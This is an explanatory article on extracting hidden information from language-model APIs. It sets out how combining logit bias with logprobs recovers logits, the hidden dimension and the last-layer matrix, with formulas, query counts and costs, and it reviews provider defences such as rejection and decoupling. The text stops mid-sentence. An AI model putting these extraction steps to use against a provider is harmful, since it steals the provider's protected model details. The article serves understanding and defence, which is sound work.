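# Restricting feature combinations in AI APIs to prevent model extraction

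## What an AI API reveals and what providers try to protect

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary paid access to compute the complete last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. They combined a setting that changes the model's scores for chosen words with one that reports its probabilities. OpenAI responded by disconnecting the two settings from each other, but kept both available.

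Customers use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers. Extraction means using the API to recover hidden information about that model. A combination restriction, the kind of defence OpenAI chose, is a rule or design change that stops two features from working together but keeps at least one of them available.

Providers keep many details of their models secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Large models are expensive to train, and knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. Yet OpenAI also sells access to its models, and every answer reveals some information about the parameters that produced it.

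### From a prompt to a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns the prompt into a hidden vector, a list of numbers from which its last step picks the next token. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, written h. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192, depending on the model's size.

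In the last step the model multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. The product is a list of logits, one raw score per token. A logit can be any positive or negative number, so the model converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary and exp is the exponential function. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

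Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and, after the prompt "Once upon a", the logit for "time" were 4 and the other two logits were 2 and 1. The exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "time" has a probability of 54.6/64.7, or 84.4%.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability after adding 4 to the logit of "dream" | Probability at temperature 2 |
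|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 4 | 84.4% | −0.17 | 25.9% | 62.9% |
| midnight | 2 | 11.4% | −2.17 | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| dream | 1 | 4.2% | −3.17 | 70.5% | 14.0% |

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax amounts to subtracting the same number (here 4.17) from every logit, so any two tokens' logprobs differ by as much as their logits do. For "time" and "midnight", that difference is 2. Someone who can read all the logprobs therefore knows all the logits up to a single shared constant. This constant doesn't matter because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

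### The settings a customer can use

Developers use logprobs to find out how sure a model is. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives the example of a program that sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model chose "Art" with a probability of 97%. A developer can automatically accept labels whose probability is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes averaging the logprobs of an answer to score how well a set of retrieved documents supports it.

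APIs usually return logprobs only for the few most likely tokens at each position, called "top-k output" here. (Some APIs also use "top-k" for a separate setting that limits which tokens the model may choose.) The less likely tokens in this output are also useful. In the headline example, "Sports" came second with 1.4%, and when the probabilities are closer, the program can show an editor both labels. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a maximum of 20 tokens per position. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so with a vocabulary that size, a customer would see logprobs for about 0.02% of the tokens at each position.

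Logit bias is a request setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. OpenAI allows values from −100, which in practice bans a token, to 100, which in practice forces it. In the table, a bias of 4 moves "dream" from last place to first. OpenAI suggests the setting for a site that publishes microwave recipes and wants the word "microwave" to appear in them. A bias of 1 often had no effect, 10 made the word appear too often, and 5 worked. Researchers also use logit bias to force outputs into a fixed format, or to shift a model's style without retraining it.

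Temperature is a number, chosen by the developer, that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5, which flattens the probabilities, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them. A developer might set it low to get consistent answers from a customer-service program, or high to get ten different slogans.

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text in which they plan and compare approaches before they answer. This helps most with programming, science and other tasks that take many steps. The trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Some providers choose not to show it in full. OpenAI bills customers for the reasoning tokens but shows them a summary at most. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the API omits the reasoning text of its model Claude Fable 5 by default and supplies a summary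 on request. Some APIs also give customers an encrypted copy of the trace to send back with later requests.

The newest models offer fewer of these controls than 2024 models did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and logprobs from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature. OpenAI lists its change under compatibility, so it probably isn't a security measure, but it does remove some controls that an attacker could use.

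### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most ambitious goal is an exact copy of the parameters, the numbers that a provider's training run produced. No attacker can get one from the model's answers alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows why with an example. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights that lead into one unit and halving all the weights that lead out changes the parameters but leaves every output the same, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying the network.

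An attacker can at best obtain a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same output as the original on every input, and even this can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero on almost every input, so an attacker has to find the rare inputs that give a nonzero output. For a two-layer network 30 units wide that takes 8-bit pixels as input, this requires on the order of 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, queries. These networks are a worst case built for the proof, and real models need not resemble them. But full recovery is still impractical for models with billions of parameters, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 attack recovered just one layer, and only up to an unknown linear transformation.

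An attacker may also want more limited information about a model's architecture, especially its hidden dimension. This tends to rise with the total number of parameters, so it gives a competitor an idea of the model's size. OpenAI evidently wants to keep this number private. It confirmed that Carlini and colleagues had correctly measured it for two GPT-3.5 models, but asked them not to publish it.

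Attackers also try to recover full output distributions, which give the probabilities of all 100,000 or so tokens, while the API shows only 20. They can use these distributions to compute the model's last layer. The distributions are also good training data, because they contain much more information about the relative likelihood of the alternatives than the single token the model produced.

The reasoning trace is also worth stealing because a competitor can train its own model on the steps as well as the conclusion. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and OpenAI describes its limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against it.

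Finally, an attacker may want a model with similar abilities without caring how the original works inside. In the method Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker sends the target many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them as closely as possible. This requires only the text of the answers, not logprobs or logit bias.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish high-fidelity extraction from imitation by what the copy should do where the original is wrong. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree, and accuracy is the share on which the copy is right. Suppose the original answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A copy with perfect fidelity reproduces all ten mistakes and also scores 90. A copy that scores 95 must disagree with the original on at least five questions, so its fidelity can't exceed 95%. A company that wants a competing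 product will prefer the more accurate copy. The perfect-fidelity copy suits someone preparing another attack, who could, for instance, search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail and then try them on the original.

Combination restrictions mostly defend against high-fidelity extraction and the theft of text the provider meant to hide. They do little to stop someone from imitating a model using its ordinary answers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their kind of attack endangers a developer more than distillation already does.

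### The customer as attacker

The attacker is an ordinary paying customer who has an account, reads the public documentation and sends requests that the API accepts. Carlini and colleagues assume that this customer knows nothing about the model's parameters and learns only from the prompts sent and the outputs returned. This excludes, for example, measuring how long the API takes to respond. An intruder in the data centre or an employee who copies files could do far more damage, but changing the API's features would not stop them.

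Money and time limit what the customer can do. Providers charge by the token, so attacks cost money. They also limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period, so an attack that needs many queries (API requests) may take too long or draw attention. A convenient way to compare attacks is by the number of queries they need per logit recovered. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of OpenAI's small model ada with fewer than 20 million queries, for about $4.

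A customer who is trying to extract a model is hard to identify. Any single request in an attack could have come from a developer testing a recipe site, and software that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests has often failed against attackers who expected it. A provider should also plan for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it. This assumption is realistic for an API because its documentation publicly lists the permitted settings.

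### Five choices for two features

If a provider finds that two features, such as logit bias and logprobs, reveal a secret when used together, it has several options.

| Choice | What customers lose | What an attacker still has |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | Nothing | A and B in the same request |
| Remove A | Control over single words | Logprobs of the top tokens |
| Remove B | Confidence scores | Logit bias, and the text it produces |
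| Remove both | Control and confidence scores | The text |
| Stop A and B from working together | Uses that need both in one request | Each feature on its own, in as many requests as the budget allows |

Removing logit bias is perhaps the simplest defence, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, but it also takes the feature away from honest users. A provider that never offered the feature loses less. Anthropic had not offered it as of 2024, and a companion web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), names Anthropic as a provider whose API was not vulnerable to the attack. Restricting the combination of features, the last row of the table, becomes more attractive once developers have built products on one of them. A provider can reject requests that use both features, or decouple them by accepting both in one request but preventing one from affecting the other's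 output.

The last choice rests on an assumption: neither feature alone leaks much at a price the attacker can afford. Write V for what the secret is worth to the attacker, C(A and B) for the cheapest attack that uses both features in one request, and C(separate) for the cheapest attack that never does. The restriction protects the secret when

C(A and B) < V < C(separate)

Blocking a combination of features deters an attacker only if V, the value of the attack to them, lies between the cost of attacking with the features combined and C(separate), the cost when each request can use only one of them. If V is below both costs, the attack isn't worthwhile even without the restriction. If V is above both, the restriction makes the attack more expensive but still worthwhile. C(separate) must also account for attacks that use both features in different requests, because a customer can send one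 request with logit bias and the next with logprobs, then combine the results.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how much more an attack costs without the combination. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found their attack ten times cheaper with both features than without logprobs. Measuring the hidden dimension of one GPT-3.5 model cost them about $200 in queries, so the same measurement would cost roughly $2,000 without the combination. That might deter a curious student, but it would hardly matter to a company that trains its own large models.

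## How logit bias and logprobs together expose a model's last layer

In early 2024, a customer of OpenAI's API could see the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and, in the same request, add a bias to as many as 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to choose which tokens the API would show. They worked through the whole vocabulary this way to get every logit for a prompt, and could compute the model's last layer from the logits for a few thousand prompts. They had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs.

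The attack no longer works in this form. Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before the paper came out in March 2024. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers have since stopped letting customers bias logits at all.

### Reading a hidden logit

In the earlier three-token example, "time", "midnight" and "dream" have logits of 4, 2 and 1. If the API shows only the top two tokens, a customer sees "time" and "midnight" but not "dream". Adding a bias of 4 to "dream" raises its logit to 5 and puts it first. The API now shows "dream" with a probability of 70.5% and "time" with 25.9%, or logprobs of −0.35 and −1.35.

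These logprobs depend on the bias as well as on the model, so the attacker has to remove its effect. Call the biased token i, and compare it with a reference token r, the token that is most likely without any bias (here "time"). Write z for a token's original logit, y for the logprob the API returns, B for the bias, and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, including the biased one. From the definition of softmax,

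yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S

yᵣ = zᵣ − log S

The attacker doesn't know S, which depends on every token in the vocabulary. But S is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts the first from the second. Moving B to the other side gives

zᵣ − zᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B

In the example, the right-hand side is −1.35 + 0.35 + 4 = 3, which matches the true difference between 4 and 1. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign in front of B, which would give −5 and make "dream" far more likely than "time". Only the main text has this error; the equations in their appendix are correct, and their code recovered logits very precisely. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same attack, discovered independently, and also has the correct sign.

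The attacker learns only the difference between each logit and the reference logit. As before, the constant shared by all the logits doesn't matter, so the attacker can set the reference logit to zero.

If the API shows the top five tokens, the attacker can use logit bias to raise four chosen tokens into the top five with each request. The reference token takes the fifth place because it has the highest logit of the tokens without a bias. Each request therefore reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests per prompt.

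An attacker could in principle drop the reference token and learn five logits per request, which would cut the number of requests to 20,000. The attacker would then have to work out S from the share of probability that the five visible tokens leave to all the others. With a large bias, this share is almost zero and is lost in the logprobs' rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tried both methods, the four-logit version recovered logits to 23 bits of precision, roughly one part in eight million, at 0.25 requests per logit. The five-logit version managed 11.5 bits and needed 0.64 requests per logit, because they often had to repeat a request with a different bias. Finlayson and colleagues found the same instability and also gave up the fifth logit.

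### Stricter limits and cheaper requests

Tighter limits on each feature would not have stopped the attack. Carlini and colleagues also considered a hypothetical API that shows only the single most likely token and allows only two values of the bias, 0 and −1. No hidden token can reach first place this way. But a bias of −1 makes the hidden token a little less likely, and the top token's probability rises as a result. If y and y′ are the top token's logprobs without and with the bias, the hidden token's original probability is

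p = [exp(y − y′) − 1] / [1/e − 1]

where e is about 2.718. In the example, lowering "midnight" by 1 raises "time" from 84.4% to 90.9%. The ratio of these two numbers is 0.928, so p = (0.928 − 1)/(0.368 − 1) = 0.114. This is the 11.4% that "midnight" had to begin with. The method takes one request per logit and is much less precise, at about 6 bits, because it infers one probability from a slight change in another.

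On the real API, the main problem was cost. The shortest possible request uses one token for the prompt and one for the answer. The gpt-3.5-turbo model added about seven tokens of overhead to every request, so an attacker paid for about nine tokens to learn four logits.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of tokens needed per logit by asking for longer answers. They gave one token a bias so high that the model had to output it at every step, and four other tokens a slightly lower bias that kept them among the five visible tokens. If the forced token is "the", the model answers "the the the" and so on. At each step, the text so far is in effect a new prompt, and the API returns the four tokens' logprobs for it. An answer of 20 tokens yields 80 logits for 28 tokens, including the overhead, or 0.35 tokens per logit instead of 2.25.

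Finlayson and colleagues also found that the same request did not always return the same logprobs. They suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware, with slightly different results. An attacker who mixed logits from different copies would get a list that matched none of them. They solved this by leaving two tokens without a bias instead of one. The difference between these two tokens' logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, but varies from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy that answered. Each request then yields three useful logits, and if there are four copies, a complete list takes about 133,000 requests on average.

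### From lists of logits to the hidden dimension

A single list of logits reveals little about the model's internals, but an attacker can find the hidden dimension h from many lists, because the model computes each one by multiplying the matrix W by a hidden vector with only h entries. A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows how this works.

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (−1, 3) |
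|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| d | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker sees the logits but neither W nor the hidden vectors. The lists for prompts 1 and 2 are not multiples of each other, but the list for prompt 3 is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt's list is also a combination of the first two, because any hidden vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. An attacker who had the first two lists and learned that prompt 3 gives −1 for a and 3 for b could calculate prompt 3's other two logits.

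The rank of a collection of lists is the largest number of them you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank stops at 2, although each list has four entries. In a real model, the rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches h and then stays there. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Real attackers start from logprobs, so they know each list of logits only up to an added constant. They can remove the constant by subtracting the list's average from each entry. The rank still can't exceed h, because the average depends linearly on the same h numbers as the logits do.

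Because computers round numbers, no list is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker can't just count the independent lists. Attackers instead use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the separate directions in which a set of vectors varies. It assigns each direction a singular value, which measures how much the vectors vary along it. For the three lists in the table, the singular values are about 8.0, 6.3 and 0. Rounding would turn the 0 into a tiny positive number, still far smaller than 6.3. Carlini and colleagues find where the ratio between one singular value and the next is largest, and take the number of singular values before that drop as h.

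"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" illustrates this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, the singular values show no sharp drop, because each prompt's list of logits adds a new direction. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stops growing.

Measuring a model's hidden dimension, h, takes far fewer requests than extracting its last layer, because the attacker needs logits for any set of more than h tokens rather than for the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, and each request reveals four logits. Collecting logits for the whole vocabulary on 4,096 prompts takes about 102 million requests. Collecting them for about 4,100 tokens on the same prompts takes only 4.2 million.

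### Recovering the matrix, up to a point

The same lists also contain most of the information in W. In the toy model, the lists for prompts 1 and 2 form a 4 × 2 matrix equal to W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker has recovered W apart from the unknown factor G. With a real model, Carlini and colleagues take the matrix from the singular value decomposition instead of from h individual lists, because combining more prompts improves the precision. This matrix also equals W times an unknown h × h matrix.

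More queries won't determine G. Doubling the first column of W in the toy model and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves every logit unchanged. For example, the row for d becomes (4, −1) and the hidden vector for prompt 2 becomes (1.5, 1), so the logit is still 4 × 1.5 − 1 = 5. The earlier layers of a network can have weights that produce the altered hidden vectors, so two models with different last layers can give identical answers to every prompt. Carlini and colleagues prove that some ambiguity of this kind remains in all the common designs of transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

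G is small compared with W. OpenAI's babbage-002, for example, has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and a vocabulary of 101,281. Its W has about 156 million entries, and its G has about 2.4 million, or 1.5% as many.

An attacker can narrow down G further because most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all the hidden vectors lie on a sphere. As Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, multiplying by W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid's shape knows how W stretches the hidden vectors, and only a rotation remains unknown. The attacker can't recover that rotation from the logits, because rotating all the hidden vectors and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves the logits unchanged.

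This refinement removes about half the unknown numbers in G, but it needs more than h²/2 lists of logits instead of slightly more than h. Carlini and colleagues tried it only on Pythia-14M, a very small model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the queries alone would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid is harder still, because with the methods they considered, the computing time grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

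Carlini and colleagues suggest another way to find G. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows 16 or 256 values. Of the infinitely many candidates for W, perhaps only one uses only those values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though particular cases may be easier.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can approximately recover the last layer from a complete ranking of the tokens, without any probabilities.

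### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six models with public weights, using the complete logits. They measured the error in the recovered matrix by using the true W to find the best possible G, then calculating the root mean square difference between the entries.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
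| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of 0.02, at least 30 times as large. In five of the six cases, the hidden dimension was exactly right or one too low. Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to normalisation, the rescaling step before the last layer. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries, which removes one direction of variation. RMSNorm, a simpler type, omits this subtraction. With a slight change to the method, Carlini and colleagues could tell from the logits which type a model used, including for OpenAI's ada and babbage.

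GPT-2 Small is the exception. Examined directly, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at the usual numerical precision, although each has 768 entries. The other 11 directions appear at higher precision, but the vectors vary very little along them. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its designers gave it.

Storing the weights in fewer bits did not protect the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same value for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, using the same number of queries each time.

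### Results on OpenAI's models

They then attacked five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024, the only commercial models they had permission in advance to attack. They had to reconstruct these models' logits through the API, using the method with longer answers.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Requests to measure it | Cost of measuring it | Error in recovered W | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
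| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | under 40 million | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | under 40 million | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. This is strong evidence that the attack works, since Carlini and colleagues could not have known the numbers beforehand. They published the first three because OpenAI had retired those models. They recovered W only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights, and afterwards deleted the data from the attack.

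The often-quoted figure of $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is therefore an extrapolation, and it applies to the cheaper of two versions.

### A second estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues did publish a number for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024, they tested version 0125, which was newer than the one Carlini and colleagues had tested. After checking their method on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete lists from OpenAI's API. The singular values dropped sharply between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

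They nevertheless guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, or 2¹², because developers have traditionally chosen powers of two. Errors in the data can also push the measurement up, since a corrupted list is unlikely to be a combination of the others and so counts as a new direction. About 500 corrupted lists would have made a dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600.

A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, argues for 4,608 instead and gives it about even odds. The post points out that 4,608 (9 × 512) suits Nvidia's A100 chip, which has 108 processing units, because both numbers are multiples of 9. Software divides a large matrix multiplication among these units, so a dimension that splits evenly wastes less of the chip.

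The measurement fits 4,608 better than 4,096, because 4,608 lies inside the observed range. The guess of 4,096 is correct only if roughly one list in twelve was corrupted. That is possible, since the API gave inconsistent answers, but Finlayson and colleagues do not show that it happened. Carlini and colleagues' confirmed measurements can't settle which number is right, because they are unpublished and concern other versions.

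Both groups estimate similar costs for extracting the last layer. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with a hidden dimension of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate $512 if the API is consistent and $2,724 if it switches between four copies.

The hidden dimension gives only a rough idea of the number of parameters. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices whose height and width are proportional to h, so doubling h roughly quadruples the size of each layer, but the attacker still has to guess the number of layers. Finlayson and colleagues reason that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, and that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses a similar number for each token. But it may be a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative sets of weights and uses only some of them for each token. In that case, according to the forum post, the total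 could be three or four times as high.

### What an attacker can do with one layer

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million of the model's 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. No one can generate text with W alone, because it only turns hidden vectors into logits, and the other 99.6% of the parameters produce those vectors. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and Finlayson and colleagues do not think that knowing the hidden dimension would help a competitor improve its own model.

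Once an attacker has h independent lists, they can calculate the rest of any new list from h of its logits, as in the toy model. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of requests needed for a complete output distribution from at least 20,000 to about 800. This helps anyone who wants to use such distributions for distillation or to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Attackers need to collect the first h lists only once, and they can share them.

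The recovered layer can also reveal tokens that a model never ranks first, whatever the prompt, which a customer could use to provoke unexpected behaviour. Because even small changes to the weights alter the layer, customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model.

A provider would have more to worry about if recovering the last layer helped an attacker recover the one before it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that their method extends that far, even though the attack lets someone calculate the earlier layers' outputs, the hidden vectors, for any prompt, apart from the unknown factor G. The method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, while the earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, which do not preserve combinations of vectors.

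Khilar argues that much of the missing information never reaches the output. In one of his toy networks, the inputs to an inner layer vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions. He could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of its matrices without affecting any output. Real models are much larger and may use more of their weights, so the proportion may not hold for them.

Researchers have recovered inner layers when they had more access than a text API gives. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used 8,193 queries to find the directions of the weight vectors in an inner layer of small image classifiers. The recovered directions had an average agreement above 0.91 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers could feed any numbers directly into that layer and read its raw output. A customer of a text API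 can send only tokens, which pass through all the earlier layers first, and sees only the model's final output.

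## Ways to break the combination, and what providers did

In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, a setting that returns the customer's prompt together with the model's continuation. Using both had given customers logprobs for the prompt's tokens as well as the generated ones. After the change, each setting still worked on its own, according to Carlini and colleagues.

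The two settings together let a customer score a text they had written in a single request. For the prompt "Once upon a time", the request returned the probability the model assigned to "upon" after "Once", "a" after "Once upon" and "time" after "Once upon a". Without echo, the customer has to send each of these beginnings as a separate prompt, and gets the next word's probability only if that word is in the top-k output.

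Echo also helped attackers, because the model produces a new list of logits for each prefix of the prompt. With a bias on four tokens, a prompt of 20 tokens and one generated token could reveal 80 logits. After this route closed, Carlini and colleagues turned to forced answers ("the the the"), which reveal the same number from one prompt token and 20 generated ones. Both methods use 21 tokens, excluding any overhead, so the restriction raised the attacker's bill only to the extent that generated tokens cost more than prompt tokens.

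It is unclear whether OpenAI was trying to prevent extraction. In October 2023, developers noticed that echo with logprobs had stopped working on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though it still worked on base models, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. This was two months before Carlini and colleagues reported their attack. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which goes back to 6 October 2023, does not mention the change.

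### Rejection and decoupling

Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar rule, under which the API would refuse any request that used both logit bias and logprobs. OpenAI instead changed its API to calculate logprobs as if the customer had set no bias, so a request can still use both.

Suppose a customer sends the prompt "Once upon a", adds a bias of 4 to "dream" and asks for the top two logprobs. As before, the model's logits before the bias are 4 for "time", 2 for "midnight" and 1 for "dream".

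| Design | Text the customer gets | Logprobs the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | "dream", with a probability of 70.5% | dream −0.35, time −1.35 |
| Rejection | None, only an error message | None |
| Decoupling | "dream", with a probability of 70.5% | time −0.17, midnight −2.17 |

Under rejection, the software returns an error if a request contains both settings. The customer can then send the bias alone and will probably get "dream", or ask for the logprobs alone and see the list in the last row.

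Under decoupling, the software in effect makes two copies of the model's logits. It adds the bias to one copy, converts the result into probabilities and draws the next token. It converts the other copy without the bias and shows the customer the two most likely tokens with their probabilities. These are "time" and "midnight" whatever bias the customer sets, so an attacker can no longer use the bias to add "dream" to the list.

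Decoupling may have a gap, because the API also reports a logprob for the token it has just generated. An attacker could force the model to output "dream" by giving it a bias of 100, then read its unbiased logprob of −3.17. Each request would reveal one logit, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 100,000 requests instead of 25,000, only four times as many.

OpenAI closed this gap. According to its chat API reference, the API returns the generated token's logprob only if the token is among the 20 most likely. Otherwise, it returns −9999.0 "to signify that the token is very unlikely". OpenAI added this rule in *chore(api): update docs*, a revision of its Python library's documentation, where it had previously promised the logprob without any condition. OpenAI does not describe the placeholder as a security measure, but decoupling would have been a much weaker defence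 without it.

With the placeholder, rejecting the combination and decoupling the features reveal nearly the same information. If an API rejects the combination, a customer can still get biased text from one request and unbiased logprobs from another, while decoupling returns both in a single request.

For honest developers, the main difference is that a rejected request is easier to notice. It produces an error that identifies the problem or at least stops the program, whereas a decoupled request succeeds but returns numbers whose meaning has changed. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer had set the logit bias of certain tokens to 100 so that the top list would contain only those tokens. When this stopped working, the developer first thought that logit bias had no effect, and only later noticed that it still changed the text.

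### The changes of early 2024

Carlini and colleagues built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected providers in December. They report in their web post that Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The developer with the missing tokens also dated OpenAI's change to 3 March, and a participant in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, described the new behaviour "as of March 4".

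OpenAI did not announce the change in its changelog, which has no entries between 9 February and 14 March 2024. It apparently emailed some customers, while others learned of the change when their programs broke. The first person to answer in the second thread still explained that a strong negative bias would remove a token from the top list, which had been correct until the beginning of March.

Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, state that both companies changed their APIs in response to the attack. A developer replying in *Logit_bias not working as expected* gave the same explanation, saying that OpenAI withdrew the biased logprobs because researchers could use many calls to work out a model's parameters.

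The combination had existed in OpenAI's chat API for only eleven weeks. OpenAI added logprobs to that API on 15 December 2023, the same month Carlini and colleagues sent their warnings. Customers of the older completions API could already combine the settings.

The visible list grew from 5 tokens to 20 at about the same time. The revision that introduced the −9999.0 placeholder also raised the documented maximum, and the participant who described the new behaviour on 4 March mentioned the longer list too. OpenAI doesn't say why it made the list longer. Without decoupling, each request would have revealed 19 logits instead of 4, since the reference token takes one place, and attackers would have needed about 5,300 requests for a complete list instead of 25,000. After decoupling, the extra 15 tokens are always the next most likely ones, and the attacker can't choose them.

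Less is known about Google's change, even though nine of the 14 people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind. Their web post says that both Google and OpenAI limited customers' ability to send requests with logprobs and logit bias together. This could mean that Google rejects such requests, but the same wording covers OpenAI's API, which went on accepting them, so it doesn't show which design Google chose. The paper says only that the new defences prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

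### Other limits on what customers can send

A provider could also remove logit bias altogether. Attackers could then no longer control which tokens appear in the list, but the change would harm honest users in the ways already described. Carlini and colleagues suggest a milder version, a block-list that lets customers forbid tokens but not make any token more likely by a chosen amount.

They write that a block-list would still prevent their attack. This is true only if the API calculates logprobs as if no token were forbidden. Otherwise, forbidding "time" in the example leaves "midnight" and "dream" as the top two, with logprobs of −0.31 and −1.31. The difference between these logprobs, 1, is also the difference between the two tokens' logits, so the customer learns about a token that the API would normally hide. An attacker could keep forbidding the visible tokens and work down the vocabulary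 as far as the length of the block-list allows.

The attacker doesn't even need to see the hidden token. Forbidding it gives its share of the probability to the others, and the top token's logprob rises from y to y′. The forbidden token's original probability is then

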